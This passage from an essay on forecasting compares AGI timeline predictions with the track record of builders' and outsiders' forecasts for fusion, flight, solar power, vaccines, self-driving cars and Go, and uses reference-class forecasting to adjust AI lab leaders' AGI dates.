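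Money can't explain every delay. ITER is an international fusion reactor in France that will never generate electricity. The countries building it signed an agreement in 2006 and planned to start it in 2016. The current schedule, from 2024, has research operations starting in 2034 and fusion with the intended fuel in 2039.

Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, writes in *Fusion power's future* that a reactor was promised in ten years when the programme was ten years old, and in 30 years when it was 30 years old. Published estimates fit this pattern less neatly. The table uses a curve fitted to the waiting times researchers estimated in 45 publications between 1985 and 2022.

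| Year of the estimate | Typical wait for the first fusion electricity | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

The implied date slipped by 29 years over the first 20 years and then stopped changing. The pause might not be real, because the publications aren't a systematic sample and some of them repeat older estimates. If it is real, the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away no longer describes the researchers' forecasts.

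The companies building reactors expect fusion sooner than that. In the Fusion Industry Association's 2022 survey, three in four companies expected to generate power during the 2030s. Helion, in which Sam Altman has invested, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. Companies have already missed earlier dates. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin hoped to have a working product within ten years, but it doesn't have one.

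People in fusion, as in AI, argue about what counts as success. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) criticises America's energy secretary for announcing that an experiment had produced more energy than it used. She hadn't counted the energy needed to make the laser beams, and with that included, the output was about 1% of the input. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* explains that the field's new phrase, a "decadal timescale", doesn't mean fusion in exactly ten years, though many readers will probably think it does.

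Optimism can help builders even when it makes their forecasts worse. A fusion insider writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fusion* that optimism "kept us going through some very black times" but also led to premature celebration.

### Technologies that came early

Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, but the two of them flew in December 1903. Wilbur later said he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since making that forecast. Outsiders were much further off, with the *New York Times* suggesting in October 1903 that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop.

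The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the whole human genome in 15 years. In 2003, two years early, it announced that it had finished. About 8% of the sequence was still missing because the technology of the time couldn't read it, and other scientists didn't fill in the last gaps until 2022. If finishing means reading the whole genome, the project took 32 years and was 17 years late.

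Solar power became cheap much sooner than outsiders expected. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way and colleagues, 2022) compiles 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost fell by about 15% a year. The American government's solar programme, which was paying for some of the work, came closer. In 2011 it set a price for large solar plants to reach by 2020, and the industry reached it in 2017.

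Before Covid-19, the fastest vaccine to be developed was the one for mumps, which took about four years. Early in 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious-disease scientist, said a Covid-19 vaccine might take 12 to 18 months, and many specialists thought that was too optimistic. In late May the head of Pfizer said his company's vaccine could be ready by the end of October. Britain authorised it on 2 December, about five weeks later than he had forecast and months earlier than Fauci had.

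In all these cases except the genome, for which this section has no outside forecast, the builders expected the technology sooner than outsiders did. So did the builders of self-driving cars, and fusion companies expected fusion sooner than fusion researchers generally did. The usual order of AGI dates therefore isn't peculiar to AI. But that order doesn't show who is right, because the builders were closer to the truth on flight, solar power and Covid-19 vaccines, and much too early on fusion and on most promises about cars.

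### AI's own record

AI researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the field began.

| When | Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | In about 50 years, a typical judge will fail to identify the computer at least 30% of the time after five minutes' conversation | Language models did this by 2025 |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
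| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Not yet |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" will more likely than not exist by 2000 | Not yet |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Within a generation, people will largely have solved the problem of creating AI | Not yet |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
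| 1999 | Ray Kurzweil | Machines will match human intelligence by 2029 | Still open |

Simon and Minsky built AI systems and led two of the field's main research groups, so they were the closest equivalent to today's lab leaders. Simon's 1965 milestone was close to ESPAI's HLMI, without the requirement that machines be cheaper. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and the typical answer for adult human-level intelligence was about 50 years. The field's leaders were therefore already predicting earlier dates than the scientists surveyed, decades before AI companies had anything to offer investors.

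Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study found no clear difference between expert and non-expert predictions, or between old predictions that had failed and recent ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that predictions of human-level AI, including those by experts, deserve little trust.

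AI Impacts sorted the same collection into finer groups and did find differences. Besides the roughly 20-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, it found that futurists gave the earliest dates and other people outside the field gave the latest. Armstrong and Sotala's non-experts probably included both futurists and people who gave much later dates, so averaging them could have hidden the pattern. But the groups are small, with only 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from everyone else.

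### The planning fallacy and its remedy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. People estimate how long a project will take by imagining its steps, and they leave out delays they can't foresee, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they still estimated only 49 days.

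Buehler and colleagues also asked people to predict how long someone else would take, and these observers tended to overestimate. If the same is true of technology forecasts, builders will predict dates that are too early and outsiders will predict dates that are too late, even if both are sincere.

The remedy, which Kahneman and Tversky called the outside view, is to ignore the details of the project and look at how similar ones turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure called reference-class forecasting:

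- choose a group of similar projects that people have already finished
- work out how far each one overran its estimate
- adjust the new estimate by the overrun at the level of certainty you want

The British government adopted his method in 2004. For a railway, planners had to add 40% to the estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. In one of the first applications, consultants raised the estimate for Edinburgh's tram from £320 million to £400 million. The tram cost £776 million, so even a careful adjustment can be far too small.

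Flyvbjerg's data also show how much the choice of group matters. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power and 120% for nuclear power. He attributes the difference to the fact that a solar farm is many copies of one small unit, so builders learn quickly, while a nuclear plant is a huge project that they have little chance to practise.

### Adjusting an AGI date

The same procedure can adjust a lab leader's date. For 11 of the forecasts above, the table gives the actual wait divided by the promised one. A ratio of 2 means the technology took twice as long as the builder said. Rose's promised wait is the middle of his range, and any company's car counts as meeting Ford's milestone.

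| Forecast | Promised wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, powered flight (1901) | 50 years | 2 years | 0.04 |
| American government, cheap solar power (2011) | 9 years | 6 years | 0.7 |
| Human Genome Project (1990) | 15 years | 13 years | 0.9 |
| Pfizer, Covid-19 vaccine (2020) | 5 months | 6 months | 1.2 |
| Brin, driverless rides (2012) | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Rose, fusion electricity (1968) | 30 years | 58 years so far | 1.9 so far |
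| Ford, cars without steering wheels (2016) | 5 years | 10 years | 2.0 |
| ITER, start of operations (2006) | 10 years | 28 years, on the current schedule | 2.8 |
| Simon, machines that can do any work (1965) | 20 years | 61 years so far | 3.1 so far |
| Musk, full autonomy (2015) | 3 years | 11 years so far | 3.7 so far |
| Simon, chess champion (1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 4.0 |

The median ratio is about 2, and the middle half of the ratios runs from 0.9 to about 3. A lab leader who said at the end of 2025 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2028 promised a three-year wait. Multiplying gives:

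- at the lower quartile: 3 × 0.87 ≈ 2.6 years, or mid-2028
- at the median: 3 × 2 = 6 years, or the end of 2031
- at the upper quartile: 3 × 3.1 ≈ 9 years, or early 2035
- at the highest ratio: 3 × 4 = 12 years, or the end of 2037

Even the highest ratio gives a date five years earlier than the surveyed researchers' date of 2042 for HLMI. So if builders of AGI are about as over-optimistic as builders of earlier technologies, their bias explains only part of the gap. But three of the ratios in the table are still growing, and their final values are unknown.

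Doubling the predicted wait also works badly when forecasters keep postponing. Doubling Musk's waits for full autonomy would have moved his 2015 forecast to late 2021, his January 2021 forecast to late 2022 and his May 2023 forecast to mid-2024, and all three would have been wrong. Each new promise came with a short wait, so doubling it added little.

The reverse happens to forecasters who settled on a date long ago. Shane Legg's 2009 forecast of 2028 implied a wait of 19 years. Doubling his wait gives 2047, while doubling the wait of someone who named the same year in 2025 gives 2031. A recent forecast should need a smaller correction because the forecaster has seen more evidence, unless they just postponed an earlier date instead of using that evidence.

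### Whether the comparison is fair

The 11 cases aren't a random sample. People remember spectacular failures, and four of the cases (flight, solar power, the genome and the vaccine) are included because they are famous exceptions. Without those four, the median ratio rises to about 2.8 and the adjusted AGI date moves to 2034. Flyvbjerg avoids this problem by collecting every project of a given type he can find, but nobody has a similar database of builders' forecasts for new technologies.

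Which of these cases AGI most resembles depends on whether today's methods will reach AGI if companies keep scaling them up, and AI researchers disagree about that. With solar power, the genome and the vaccine, the builders already had a method that worked and mainly needed money and practice. If AGI is like those cases, their ratios of 0.7 to 1.2 move the 2028 date only slightly, to between the end of 2027 and mid-2029. Simon's machines needed ideas that nobody had yet, and if AGI is more like his predictions, the date moves to 2035 or later.

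Deployment is also easier for software. Waymo has to map each city, buy cars and persuade regulators, while an AI company can release a new model to millions of people on the same day. In 2015 a self-driving car already worked well enough to carry a blind man alone through Austin, and much of the delay came after that. HLMI requires only feasibility, so it leaves out this kind of delay. But it includes driving, so HLMI's builders still have to solve the physical problems that held up the cars. Safety could slow software down too, if mistakes by an unsupervised AI system are as harmful as mistakes on a freeway.

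AI has also reached some milestones much sooner than forecasters expected, including the Olympiad gold medal, which it won ten years before superforecasters had predicted. The board game Go is an even clearer example, because both a builder and an outsider forecast the same event. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best human players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

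Coulom's date was earlier than Hut's, as usual, but he still overestimated the wait by a factor of about five. Adding his forecast to the 11 cases lowers the median ratio only slightly, to about 1.8. His case is also unusual because a different team built the winning program, using a method he didn't have. Today's lab leaders may be in the same position, since any of them could be wrong about their own company's progress and still see a rival reach AGI first.
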